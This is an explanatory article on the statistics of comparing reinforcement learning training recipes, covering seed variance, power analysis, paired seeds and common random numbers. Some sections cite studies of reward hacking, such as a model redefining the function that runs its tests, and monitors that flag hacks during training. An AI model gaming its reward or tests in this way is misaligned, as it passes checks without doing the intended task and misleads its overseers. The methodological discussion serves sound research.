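# Paired seeds, common random numbers and checkpoint branching in reinforcement learning comparisons

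## Why comparing two reinforcement learning recipes takes many runs

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring rule gives each action a number called the reward, and an update makes actions with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to make it better at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

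Developers keep changing how they train models with reinforcement learning, and to find out whether a change helped, they compare two *recipes*. A recipe is everything the developer chooses, including the starting model, the pool of training problems, the algorithm, and settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update). A *run* is one complete training of a model from a stated starting point. The runs that include the change under test form the treatment *arm* of the comparison, and the runs without it form the control arm. The smallest comparison has one run per arm, but its result is hard to interpret because repeating the same recipe can produce a noticeably different model.

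The differences come from chance, or from a computer's simulation of it. Training software makes its random choices using a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Researchers usually repeat a run by changing only the seed.

### How luck in one step reaches the next

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Each puzzle gives four numbers and a target, and the model must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target.

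At each training step, the software draws four puzzles and the model writes eight responses to each. The eight responses differ because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A checker then computes a reward for each response. The algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for the same puzzle. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less probable. The adjusted model writes the responses for the next step, and the run ends after 300 steps.

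A full run uses 1,200 puzzles from a training set of 9,909, so two runs with different seeds share about an eighth of their puzzles. Sampling the responses adds more randomness, which GRPO can amplify because it learns from differences in reward within a group. If all eight responses to a puzzle fail, or all eight succeed, each one is average and the puzzle contributes nothing to the update. This happens often. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a mathematics run that logged zero loss on 70% of its steps.

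Suppose the model uses a rewarding trick in one response out of 200. A step with 32 responses has about a 15% chance of containing it. The trick may first appear in one run's first step and in another's twelfth. The two runs then train on different data, because the model that found the trick early produces it more often, and the reward for each use makes further uses more likely.

Feng and colleagues saw runs drift apart in this way. Besides the solve rate, they measured *failure disclosure*, which is how often a model admitted that it had failed on the puzzles it got wrong. The reward covered only correct answers, so it did not encourage honesty about failure. Over 20 runs of one recipe, the standard deviation of the disclosure rate (roughly, a run's typical distance from the average) was 0.061 at step 15 and 0.185 at step 300, while the average stayed between 0.63 and 0.71 throughout.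 The runs did not simply continue in the direction they had started, since their ranking at step 150 was a poor predictor of their ranking at step 300. Even tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic could redirect a run.

A rare behavior that earns high reward is often *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a programming environment where the model should write code that passes a set of tests, but can also redefine the function that runs them. Each training step has 16 prompts with 16 responses each, so a hack that occurs in one of every 200 responses would appear in about 72% of steps. Using more responses per step shortens the wait for a rare hack, but its timing still depends on chance.

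A *countermeasure* is a change to training meant to prevent hacking. In the versions that Wong and colleagues tried, a monitor flags suspicious responses, and training then penalises or drops them. Testing a countermeasure means comparing two recipes, one with it and one without. Wong and colleagues trained each version with ten seeds and reported the share of runs that ended up hacking. Another measure is when hacking takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. The onset also varies between repeated runs of one recipe.

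### Why responses do not count as the sample

After training, a team tests each model on a fixed set of prompts. Feng and colleagues collected 480 responses per run, using 20 prompts with eight samples each under three sampling seeds. All 480 responses come from a single set of weights and share whatever luck went into those weights, so 480 is not the sample size for comparing recipes. Collecting more responses measures this one model more precisely, but it doesn't show how different the next model from the same recipe would be, and a claim about a recipe is about that next model. Feng and colleagues therefore use the run as their unit of analysis, not the prompt or the response.

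Two kinds of variation are mixed together in any measured rate. If σ is the run-to-run standard deviation of the true rate, p the rate itself and m the number of independent test responses, the variance of the measured rate is approximately

σ² + p(1 − p)/m.

The second term is evaluation noise. A longer test shrinks it and leaves σ² exactly where it was.

Confusing evaluation noise with variation between runs can lead to badly wrong conclusions, as the disclosure figures show. Each run had roughly 280 failed responses to judge, which gives evaluation noise of about 0.03. Someone who compared one treatment run with one control run and treated the responses as the sample would call any gap above 0.08 statistically significant. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.185, so two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.08 about three times in four.

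The same problem occurred in *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained three runs for each of two reward objectives and measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence. Every run showed a statistically significant effect against its own controls. Yet under one objective the effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the sign depended on the seed. The variation between runs also exceeded the difference between the objectives.

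Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, has the same problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used it to teach models to reason in Greek. When they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and about five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. Their test's size implied an error bar of 3.4 points either way.

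Sometimes, though, the spread between runs may come mostly from the test being short. On a separate set of 100 puzzles, with the model always choosing its most probable token, the solve rates of Feng and colleagues' 20 runs had a standard deviation of 0.045. A 100-item test would produce about that much scatter by itself. If that were the only source of spread, lengthening the test would take far fewer resources than adding runs.

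### How many runs an ordinary comparison needs

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, ran into this problem years before language models made it expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Papers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs.

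Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, gave a similar demonstration with another algorithm. They presented two groups of five runs as rival methods, obtained p = 0.031, and then revealed that the code was identical. An *A/A pair* is two runs of the same recipe, compared to see how much results differ when nobody has deliberately changed anything. To address the problem, Colas and colleagues proposed power analysis, a standard statistical tool for choosing the number of runs in advance, based on the spread between runs and the smallest difference worth detecting.

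The calculation is short. Let σ now stand for the standard deviation of the measured outcome across runs of one recipe, δ for the true difference between the recipes, and n for the number of runs in each arm. The average of n independent runs has variance σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n, so its standard error is s = σ√(2/n). A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96s. If the true gap is δ, the observed gaps scatter around δ with the same standard error, and 80% of them fall above δ − 0.84s. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (a *power* of 80%), that point has to reach the threshold, which means δ = (1.96 + 0.84)s. Solving for n gives

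n per arm ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ².

Halving the difference one hopes to detect quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma's own runs had a standard deviation of about 0.05, and from this he calculates that detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per arm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. He also warns that the σ in the formula must measure the spread across independent runs, not across successive checkpoints of one run or across test prompts.

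Across Feng and colleagues' 20 runs, solve rates varied much less than disclosure rates. Solve rates ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, with a standard deviation of 0.047, so detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 14 runs per arm. Disclosure rates ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, with a standard deviation of 0.185, so detecting the same difference would take about 215 runs per arm, and detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 54. The same formula gives the following counts for their other experiments.

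| Model and task | Runs measured | Solve-rate SD | Runs per arm to detect 0.05 | Disclosure SD | Runs per arm to detect 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.047 | 14 | 0.185 | 54 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.034 | 8 | 0.255 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path in a grid | 20 | 0.044 | 13 | 0.349 | 191 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.122 | 94 | 0.281 | 124 |
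| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, PPO algorithm | 8 | 0.013 | 2 | 0.047 | 4 |

The smallest run counts are too low, because the formula treats σ as known, while a test on a few runs has to allow for error in estimating it. The PPO runs (proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm) also solved fewer puzzles, so the algorithm may not be the reason their results varied so little.

In every row, disclosure varies more than the solve rate. The most likely reason is that the reward pushes every run towards solving puzzles, whatever its seed, but lets disclosure drift. Feng and colleagues tested this idea with a phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question." When the examples in the model's earlier training contained the phrase but gave no rule for when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to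 use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at step 300. A team therefore cannot use the σ of its headline score for a behaviour that the reward does not constrain. The score also does not help to identify unusual runs, because solve rate and disclosure were essentially uncorrelated across the 20 runs of the main experiment.

Reward hacking is somewhat different, because the reward favours a hack once the model has found it. Much of the luck is in when the model finds the hack, so a measurement at a fixed step can catch some runs before hacking starts and others after.

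Some settings are less noisy than this. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to work as a software agent, and they differed by only about 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 on another. The gains it reports, including 5.4 points on a test of fixing real software bugs, are much larger than those differences. A few runs can be enough when the effect is large and the spread between runs is small.

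It is hard to know that the spread is small, because three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated 4.4 points from theirs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Small pilots also tend to underestimate the spread. Colas and colleagues describe a case that needed 17 runs per arm, in which a pilot of five could plausibly underestimate the spread by 40% and lead the experimenter to plan for seven. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which may exceed the whole budget for a language model.

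Deng and colleagues' 325 runs, on models with at most 4 billion parameters, took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 28 hours per run. At that rate, the 108 runs for one comparison of disclosure rates would take about 3,000 processor-hours. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, at the stricter standard of 90% power, they would need about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect and 40 to detect an effect half that size, and they didn't have the resources for either.

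Three designs are meant to reduce the number of runs needed. *Paired seeds* match each treatment run with a control run that uses the same seed, so that subtracting one result from the other cancels the luck they share. This applies the older technique of *common random numbers*. *Checkpoint branching* trains a single run part of the way, saves its complete state, and continues from there both with and without the change, so that the two arms have the same early history. A *within-run comparison* applies the change to only some of the steps or prompts of one run and uses the rest as the control.

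## How much pairing helps when runs are few

Pairing works when a seed that is lucky for one arm is also lucky for the other. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a seed that starts a simulated agent in a difficult position. Two algorithms given that seed may both score badly while the better one still scores higher, so the difference between their scores is more informative than either score. How much more depends on the *seed-level correlation*, ρ, which is the correlation across seeds between the treatment and control outcomes at the same seed.

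### The variance of a paired difference

Let A be the outcome of a treatment run and B the outcome of the control run with the same seed, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B across seeds. At a given seed, A lies some distance a from its average and B lies some distance b from its own, so the difference A − B lies a − b from its average. The square of that is a² + b² − 2ab. Averaged over seeds, a² becomes σ_A², b² becomes σ_B², and ab becomes the covariance, which equals ρσ_Aσ_B by the definition of a correlation. Therefore

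Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

With independent seeds, ρ is zero and the last term disappears. Averaging over n pairs divides the expression by n. If both arms have the same spread σ, the average difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, compared with 2σ²/n for independent runs. Pairing then has the same effect on the variance as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ), which gives an *effective sample size* of n/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 doubles the effective sample size, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

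The number of runs needed shrinks by the same factor. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in Feng and colleagues' disclosure rates took 54 runs per arm. With ρ = 0.5, the same comparison would take 27 pairs. With ρ = 0.9, the formula gives between five and six pairs, although a t-test on so few runs would need about eight.

Pairing helps less when the arms have different spreads. If one arm's standard deviation is three times the other's, even a perfect correlation reduces the variance of the difference only from 10 units to 4, which is equivalent to using 2.5 times as many unpaired runs. The spreads could easily differ in a test of a countermeasure. If the countermeasure works so well that every treated run ends with almost no hacking, the treated arm hardly varies, and there is little shared variation for pairing to cancel.

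Pairing does not change what the experiment estimates, because the average of A − B equals the average of A minus the average of B, whatever the correlation between them. So if the team draws its seeds at random, n pairs estimate the same average effect as n independent runs per arm. Repeating the comparison at a single seed would estimate the effect only at that seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, therefore recommend using new seeds for every pair, covering as many sources of randomness as possible, and giving both members of the pair the same seeds.

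### A simulator in which pairing helped a great deal

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured ρ in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households all learn by reinforcement learning. The government sets taxes, and the households decide how much to work and save. In the treatment arm, the government can also pay a universal basic income, an equal sum to every household. Sharma trained both arms with the same 22 seeds for each of three government goals: raising gross domestic product (GDP), lowering inequality, and a mixture of the two.

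The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and five of the six were above 0.9. They covered GDP per head and the Gini coefficient of wealth, an index of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one household has everything). Sharma then analysed the same 44 runs in two ways, first through the within-seed differences and then as if the two arms had nothing in common. Both analyses give the same estimated effects, but the 95% intervals are very different. These are the results for the mixed goal:

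| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired interval | Interval ignoring the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| GDP per head (hundred thousands) | −0.94 | −3.14 to 1.26 | −23.05 to 21.17 |
| Tax as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

For wealth inequality, pairing made the interval 4.6 times narrower, which would take about 21 times as many runs without pairing. For GDP, it made the interval ten times narrower, equivalent to about 100 times as many runs. Across all three goals, four of the twelve paired intervals exclude zero, and none of the unpaired ones do. Where ρ was 0.68, the interval narrowed by only about 40% and still included zero.

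Sharma suggests that training in this simulator settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. The measurements fit this account fairly well for GDP, where the typical gap between two runs with the same seed was only 6% to 15% of the variation across seeds. For wealth inequality, the gap was 50% to 70%. Correlations this high may not hold for language models, where small differences between two runs can grow with every update.

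### What pairing costs

Sharma describes pairing at zero correlation as equivalent to independent evaluation, with no loss of efficiency. That is correct for the variance itself, but experimenters have to estimate the variance from their runs, and pairing leaves them less information to estimate it from.

A t-test allows for this uncertainty by replacing the usual 1.96 with a larger multiplier. The multiplier depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. Three runs in one arm provide two, because estimating the average uses one up, so two arms provide four. Subtracting within pairs leaves only three differences, which provide two. In general, with n runs per arm, the unpaired test has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom and the paired test has n − 1.

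The multiplier is 4.303 with two degrees of freedom and 2.776 with four, so if ρ is zero, three pairs give an interval about 55% wider than an unpaired analysis of the same number of runs. The larger multiplier allows for a less reliable estimate of the standard deviation. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an estimate from three of them will be less than half the true standard deviation about 22% of the time, compared with about 9% for an estimate with four degrees of freedom.

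Pairing has to cancel enough luck to make up for the larger multiplier. The break-even correlation is the one at which the two intervals have equal width:

t₍ₙ₋₁₎ · σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n) = t₍₂ₙ₋₂₎ · σ√(2/n),

and solving for ρ gives

ρ = 1 − (t₍₂ₙ₋₂₎ / t₍ₙ₋₁₎)².

For three runs per arm, this is 1 − (2.776/4.303)², or about 0.58. The table gives the values for other sample sizes and the smallest p-values that permutation tests can produce.

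| Runs per arm | Multiplier, paired | Multiplier, unpaired | Break-even ρ | Smallest p, paired permutation test | Smallest p, unpaired permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.776 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3.182 | 2.447 | 0.41 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 2.306 | 0.31 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 2.365 | 2.145 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 2.101 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

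The break-even values are approximate because they assume normal outcomes, equal spreads and a correct estimate of the spread in each analysis. Small samples underestimate the standard deviation slightly on average, and correcting for that lowers the break-even values for 3, 5 and 10 runs to about 0.53, 0.27 and 0.11.

With Sharma's 22 pairs, the multiplier is 2.080 with pairing and 2.018 without, a 3% increase that is too small to affect his conclusions. But he also reports that pairing helps most with the fewest seeds, where the increase is large enough to matter. His calculations for those cases use standard errors from subsets of the 22 seeds, and they omit the increase because they approximate power with the normal distribution, which doesn't depend on degrees of freedom.

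### The limits of permutation tests

A permutation test is attractive for reinforcement learning because it does not need normally distributed outcomes. If the treatment does nothing, it is arbitrary which run of a pair carries the treatment label, so each within-pair difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. For n pairs, the test goes through all 2ⁿ combinations of signs and counts those with an average difference at least as large as the observed one.

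A paired permutation test gives its smallest p-value when every pair favours the same method. Only the observed signs and their exact reverse are then as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ for n pairs. With five pairs that is 2/32, or 0.0625, so even a very large effect cannot reach the 5% level. In the unpaired version, there are 252 ways to assign the labels among all ten runs. If every treated run beats every control run, the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

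*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a half-billion-parameter model, using the same three seeds for each. The worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one on all four measures. Even so, with only three seeds, a permutation test could not return a p-value below 0.25 with pairing or 0.10 without. Drawing a stronger statistical conclusion from such data requires assuming something about the shape of the distribution, as the t-test does.

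Testing several hypotheses raises the required number of pairs further. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) compares methods for training language agents over eight paired seeds, with six main comparisons. It uses Holm's correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six. With eight pairs, the lowest possible corrected p-value is 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, which seven pairs could not have reached.

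The sign-flipping test also assumes that the paired differences are symmetric around zero when the treatment has no effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, states this assumption explicitly. Equal averages in the two arms are not enough, because a treatment that slightly improves most runs and ruins a few could leave the average unchanged and still make the differences asymmetric. The same study averages the checkpoints of each run before testing, so that each seed counts once however often it was measured.

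Resampling does not solve the problem of having few pairs either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed differences and takes an interval from the averages of those samples. Its code example has five pairs. If all the observed differences have the same sign, every resampled average has that sign too, so the interval must exclude zero. With three pairs, a treatment that does nothing will produce three differences of the same sign one time in four, and each time the bootstrap interval would wrongly indicate an effect.

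### When the correlation is negative

The same textbook states that pairing reduces variance compared with two independent groups, but this holds only if ρ is positive. If a seed that raises the outcome in one arm lowers it in the other, the two changes add up in the within-pair difference and increase its variance.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to change a grammatical preference in GPT-2, a small language model. One arm strengthened the preference, another weakened it and a third reversed it, all with the same five seeds. The strengthening arm raised the preference score by 0.66 to 0.84, and the weakening arm lowered it by 0.38 to 0.49. The seeds with the largest increases also tended to have the largest decreases, perhaps because some seeds make the model respond more strongly to any training.

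The correlation between those two arms is −0.97, so pairing makes the variance of their difference 1.9 times what independent seeds would give. The weakening and reversing arms shift the score in the same direction. Their correlation is +0.97, and pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a factor of about 29.

A countermeasure against reward hacking could also produce a negative correlation. Suppose a seed leads the model to find a hack early. Without the countermeasure, the model has more time to learn the hack, and the run ends with a high hacking rate. With the countermeasure, the model is penalized early and may learn to avoid hacking altogether. Seeds that lead the model to find the hack late could show the opposite pattern.

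Two runs of the same recipe that share randomness cannot be negatively correlated. *Cord* (2026), a paper on text generation, includes a proof that covers this case. When two outcomes come from the same distribution and share part of their randomness, their covariance equals the variance of the expected outcome given the shared part, and a variance is never negative. A strong correlation in A/A pairs therefore doesn't show that treatment and control will be positively correlated.

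When the correlation ρ between arms is negative, ignoring the pairs during the analysis makes the interval too narrow. The strengthening and weakening arms of GPT-2 differ by 1.16, with a margin of ±0.15 in the paired analysis and ±0.09 in an unpaired analysis of the same runs. The smaller margin is misleading because the unpaired formula assumes independent arms and so leaves out the variance added by the negative correlation. Only separate seeds would have removed that variance. When ρ is positive, an unpaired analysis of shared seeds gives an interval that is too wide, which wastes information but does not produce extra false positives.

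### Choosing the analysis before seeing the results

An estimate of ρ from three training pairs is nearly useless for deciding whether to use the paired test. If the true correlation is zero and the outcomes are normal, the estimate will exceed the break-even value of 0.58 about 30% of the time, and its absolute value will exceed 0.9 about 29% of the time.

The three runs per objective in *Why2Speak* show how unstable an estimate of the correlation between paired runs can be. Rewarding accuracy alone gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and a reward that also encouraged dependence on reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The runs were independent, so any way of matching them is arbitrary. Matching them by seed number gives a correlation of −1.00, and another matching gives +0.95. Even if the runs are matched the second way, pairing gives a wider margin for the difference between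 the rewards (±0.17) than an unpaired comparison (±0.15), because the effects of rewarding accuracy alone varied almost four times as much as those of the other reward.

Choosing the test after seeing the results also makes false positives more likely. If two tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, reporting whichever is significant can raise the rate to as much as 10%. Choosing by the estimated correlation can also bias the result, because the estimate tends to be high when the few observed differences happen to agree closely, which is also when the paired test is most likely to underestimate the spread.

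A few runs often agree closely by chance. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each of their algorithms with 20 seeds on eight simulated robot tasks and calculated how the 95% interval narrows as seeds are added. On average, its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, though, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from all 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. Someone who saw only the three-seed interval could not have known that later runs would differ more.

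Rare failures make this worse. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that fails badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case the experimenter overestimates the average and underestimates the spread. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives the same probability that ten runs will miss the worst 5% of seeds among 1,000 trained image classifiers. A few paired differences can miss a rare failure in either arm just as easily.

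Published advice nevertheless generally favours pairing. Patterson and colleagues recommend the paired t-test, and prefer to report a confidence interval for the difference because it also shows the size of the effect. Bouthillier and colleagues go further and write, "In doubt, it is better to pair." They consider pairing harmless even when the two methods share little that a seed could match. Part of their argument mistakenly gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B, but it is √(σ_A² + σ_B²). The sum is the largest standard deviation any difference can have, reached at ρ = −1, so showing that a paired difference never exceeds it does not show that pairing helps.

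Their advice is still reasonable for the number of runs they have in mind. They recommend 29 runs per method, which is enough to detect reliably that one method beats the other in three runs out of four. The break-even correlation is only about 0.04 at 29 pairs, but it rises to 0.58 at three pairs. With so few pairs the same advice is risky, because it depends on a correlation that researchers cannot check from the experiment itself.

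A team with three runs per arm needs outside evidence of a high correlation ρ between paired outcomes before it commits to a paired test. Earlier paired runs with a similar treatment and the same outcome measure could provide that evidence. Without it, separate seeds and an unpaired test are safer. The team could also share seeds and commit to an unpaired test if it has good reason to rule out a negative correlation. The t-test is a poor fit for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a run ended up hacking, with or without pairs.

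A team planning a larger experiment can analyse paired differences without assuming that pairing will reduce the number of runs needed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* does this for eight comparisons with matched seeds. It tests the within-seed differences, but calculates the number of runs for a new experiment as if the arms were independent. If the arms turn out to be positively correlated, the new experiment has more power than planned.

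## What two runs share when they share a seed

Randomness enters a language-model run in several places, and one seed setting controls only some of them, so two arms given the same seed can still differ by chance.

### Where chance enters a run

| Source of chance | What it affects | Does one seed setting fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The starting values of any weights added for training, such as adapters (small trainable matrices attached to a frozen model) | Yes, if the software sets the seed before creating them |
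| Prompt order | Which problems the model sees at each step | Yes, as long as both arms make the same earlier draws |
| Token sampling | The text of every response | Only if the program that generates text accepts a seed for each request |
| Environment and tools | Simulated users, search results, time limits, the speed of outside programs | Only the parts that accept a seed |
| Grader | The reward, if another model assigns it by sampling text | Only if the grader has a seed of its own; a fixed checking program usually needs none |
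| Evaluation sampling | The measured score of the finished model | Usually a separate setting |
| Hardware arithmetic | The last digits of every computed probability | No |

Hardware arithmetic is the least obvious reason two runs with the same seed can differ. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition rounds away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests it is processing at once. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, variation in batch size is the largest source of differences between repeated outputs. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which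 one the software picks, and the rest of the response continues from that token.

Two runs with identical settings can produce different reward curves, and by default they do in verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, Hu, Huang and colleagues trace the differences to the arithmetic and to how requests are scheduled, routed between servers, and grouped into batches.

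### How one extra draw breaks the pairing

Even when a seed controls a source of randomness, two runs that share the seed can use different random numbers for the same step. Each part of a program that needs a random number ordinarily takes the next one in the generator's sequence. For example, a simplified training program might use one number to choose a prompt and one to sample the response. The treatment adds a random audit, which uses one more number per response to decide whether a stricter monitor should check that response.

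| Number in the sequence | Use in the control run | Use in the treatment run |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Choose prompt 1 | Choose prompt 1 |
| 2nd | Sample response 1 | Sample response 1 |
| 3rd | Choose prompt 2 | Decide whether to audit response 1 |
| 4th | Sample response 2 | Choose prompt 2 |
| 5th | Choose prompt 3 | Sample response 2 |

From the third random number onwards, the two runs use the same sequence for different purposes. The second prompt already differs between them, even if the audit never finds anything.

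*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) analyses this fault in epidemic simulations. Suppose a simulated vaccine does nothing, but the program draws a number for each vaccinated person to check whether it worked. Those draws shift all the later ones, so people who have nothing to do with the vaccine fall ill at different times. A missing draw has the same effect. If a working vaccine prevents an infection, the program no longer draws an incubation period for that person, and the number it would have used helps determine what happens to the next person instead.

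The average difference between the arms remains correct, but Buffalo and colleagues warn that the correlation may vanish or even turn negative.

Language models are especially prone to this because their responses vary in length. Sampling each token uses random numbers, so if one arm's response is a single token longer, every later draw from a shared generator shifts. This can happen even if the treatment itself adds no draws.

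### Giving every draw its own key

The classic remedy is to give each purpose a separate random stream. With one stream for prompt order, one for token sampling and one for audits, an extra audit no longer changes the prompts. But a longer response still shifts every later draw within the token stream.

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for simulations that follow individual people. Each kind of decision has its own stream of random numbers. At every time step, the program moves the stream to a position that depends only on the step, then gives each person the number at a fixed place in the list that follows. One person's extra decision therefore cannot change anyone else's number.

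Buffalo and colleagues do away with the sequence altogether. They use a *counter-based generator*, a function that turns a seed and a label into a random-looking number and keeps no memory of earlier calls. The label, or key, describes the event that needs the number. Applied to a language-model run, the procedure would be:

1. Choose one base seed for the pair of runs, and name each purpose, such as "prompt order" or "token".
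2. For each token, build a key from the purpose, the training step, the prompt's identity, the sample index (which of the eight responses to that prompt it is) and the position in the response.
3. Compute the random number from the base seed and the key.
4. Give any draw that only the treatment needs a purpose name of its own.
5. Run the treatment with its effect switched off, and check that the shared draws match those of the control.

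A mismatch in the last step proves that something is misaligned, but Buffalo and colleagues point out that something can still be misaligned when there is a match.

If the keys leave out the sample index, all eight responses to a puzzle use the same random numbers and come out identical, so GRPO has nothing to compare. If the keys include something that the treatment changes, such as the current average reward, the arms stop sharing random numbers as soon as that quantity differs between them.

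The experimenter also has to decide which events in the two arms count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a patient who has an appointment with one nurse in the first simulation and another in the second. The random number could belong to the appointment or to that particular pair of patient and nurse. The same choice arises in training if a countermeasure removes some prompts, so that the third place in a batch holds different problems in the two arms. Keying the random numbers by prompt instead of by place lets each problem keep its numbers wherever it appears. The program can also preserve the order of the remaining prompts by assigning each prompt a keyed random number and sorting by it.

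Current training software does not necessarily work this way. In verl's deterministic mode, the sampling seed for each request is the base seed plus the number of the server copy that handles it. This is enough to repeat an identical run, but the seed does not depend on the step or the sample. Corresponding requests in two arms therefore get different random numbers if they go to different server copies. Two requests for the same prompt on the same copy would also start from the same seed, which could produce duplicate responses within a group.

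Klein and colleagues measured how much alignment matters by comparing their scheme with a single shared generator that also had matched seeds. They simulated a five-year extension of a male circumcision programme to prevent HIV. Estimating the infections averted after five years to a given precision took 24 times as many simulations with the single generator as with their scheme. The ratio fell to 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50, because by then the programme had affected almost everyone in the simulation.

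For a package of measures against severe bleeding after childbirth, alignment reduced the number of simulations needed 38-fold when the package reached 10% of mothers, but only threefold when it reached 90%. In these examples, shared randomness helped most when the treatment left most of the system unchanged. A change to a language model's training affects more of the system, because each update alters the weights that produce every later response.

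### When shared numbers are certain to help

Common random numbers date back to simulations in the 1950s, according to Klein and colleagues. Engineers used them to compare designs, such as two ways of running a service counter, by sending the same simulated customers through both. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, worked out conditions under which the technique is guaranteed to reduce variance.

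The main condition is *monotonicity*. Raising any one of the shared random numbers, while the others stay fixed, must never move the two outcomes in opposite directions. The proof is short for a single random number U. Let the outcomes be A = f(U) and B = g(U), where neither function ever decreases, and let U′ be a second, independent draw. Then

[f(U) − f(U′)] × [g(U) − g(U′)] ≥ 0,

because the two brackets can't have opposite signs. Averaging the left-hand side gives 2E[AB] − 2E[A]E[B], which is twice the covariance of A and B. The covariance therefore cannot be negative, and the same result holds for outcomes that depend on many independent random numbers.

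A queue with one server meets the condition. Each customer's service begins when the customer arrives or when the previous customer leaves, whichever is later, so a longer service time or a later arrival can only delay departures, whether the server is fast or slow. Two such queues that share random numbers therefore never have negatively correlated departure times. The guarantee can fail if a change in the order of events alters what happens next, as it may when different classes of customers join one queue, so Glasserman and Yao's practical advice is to "look at what happens when events change order."

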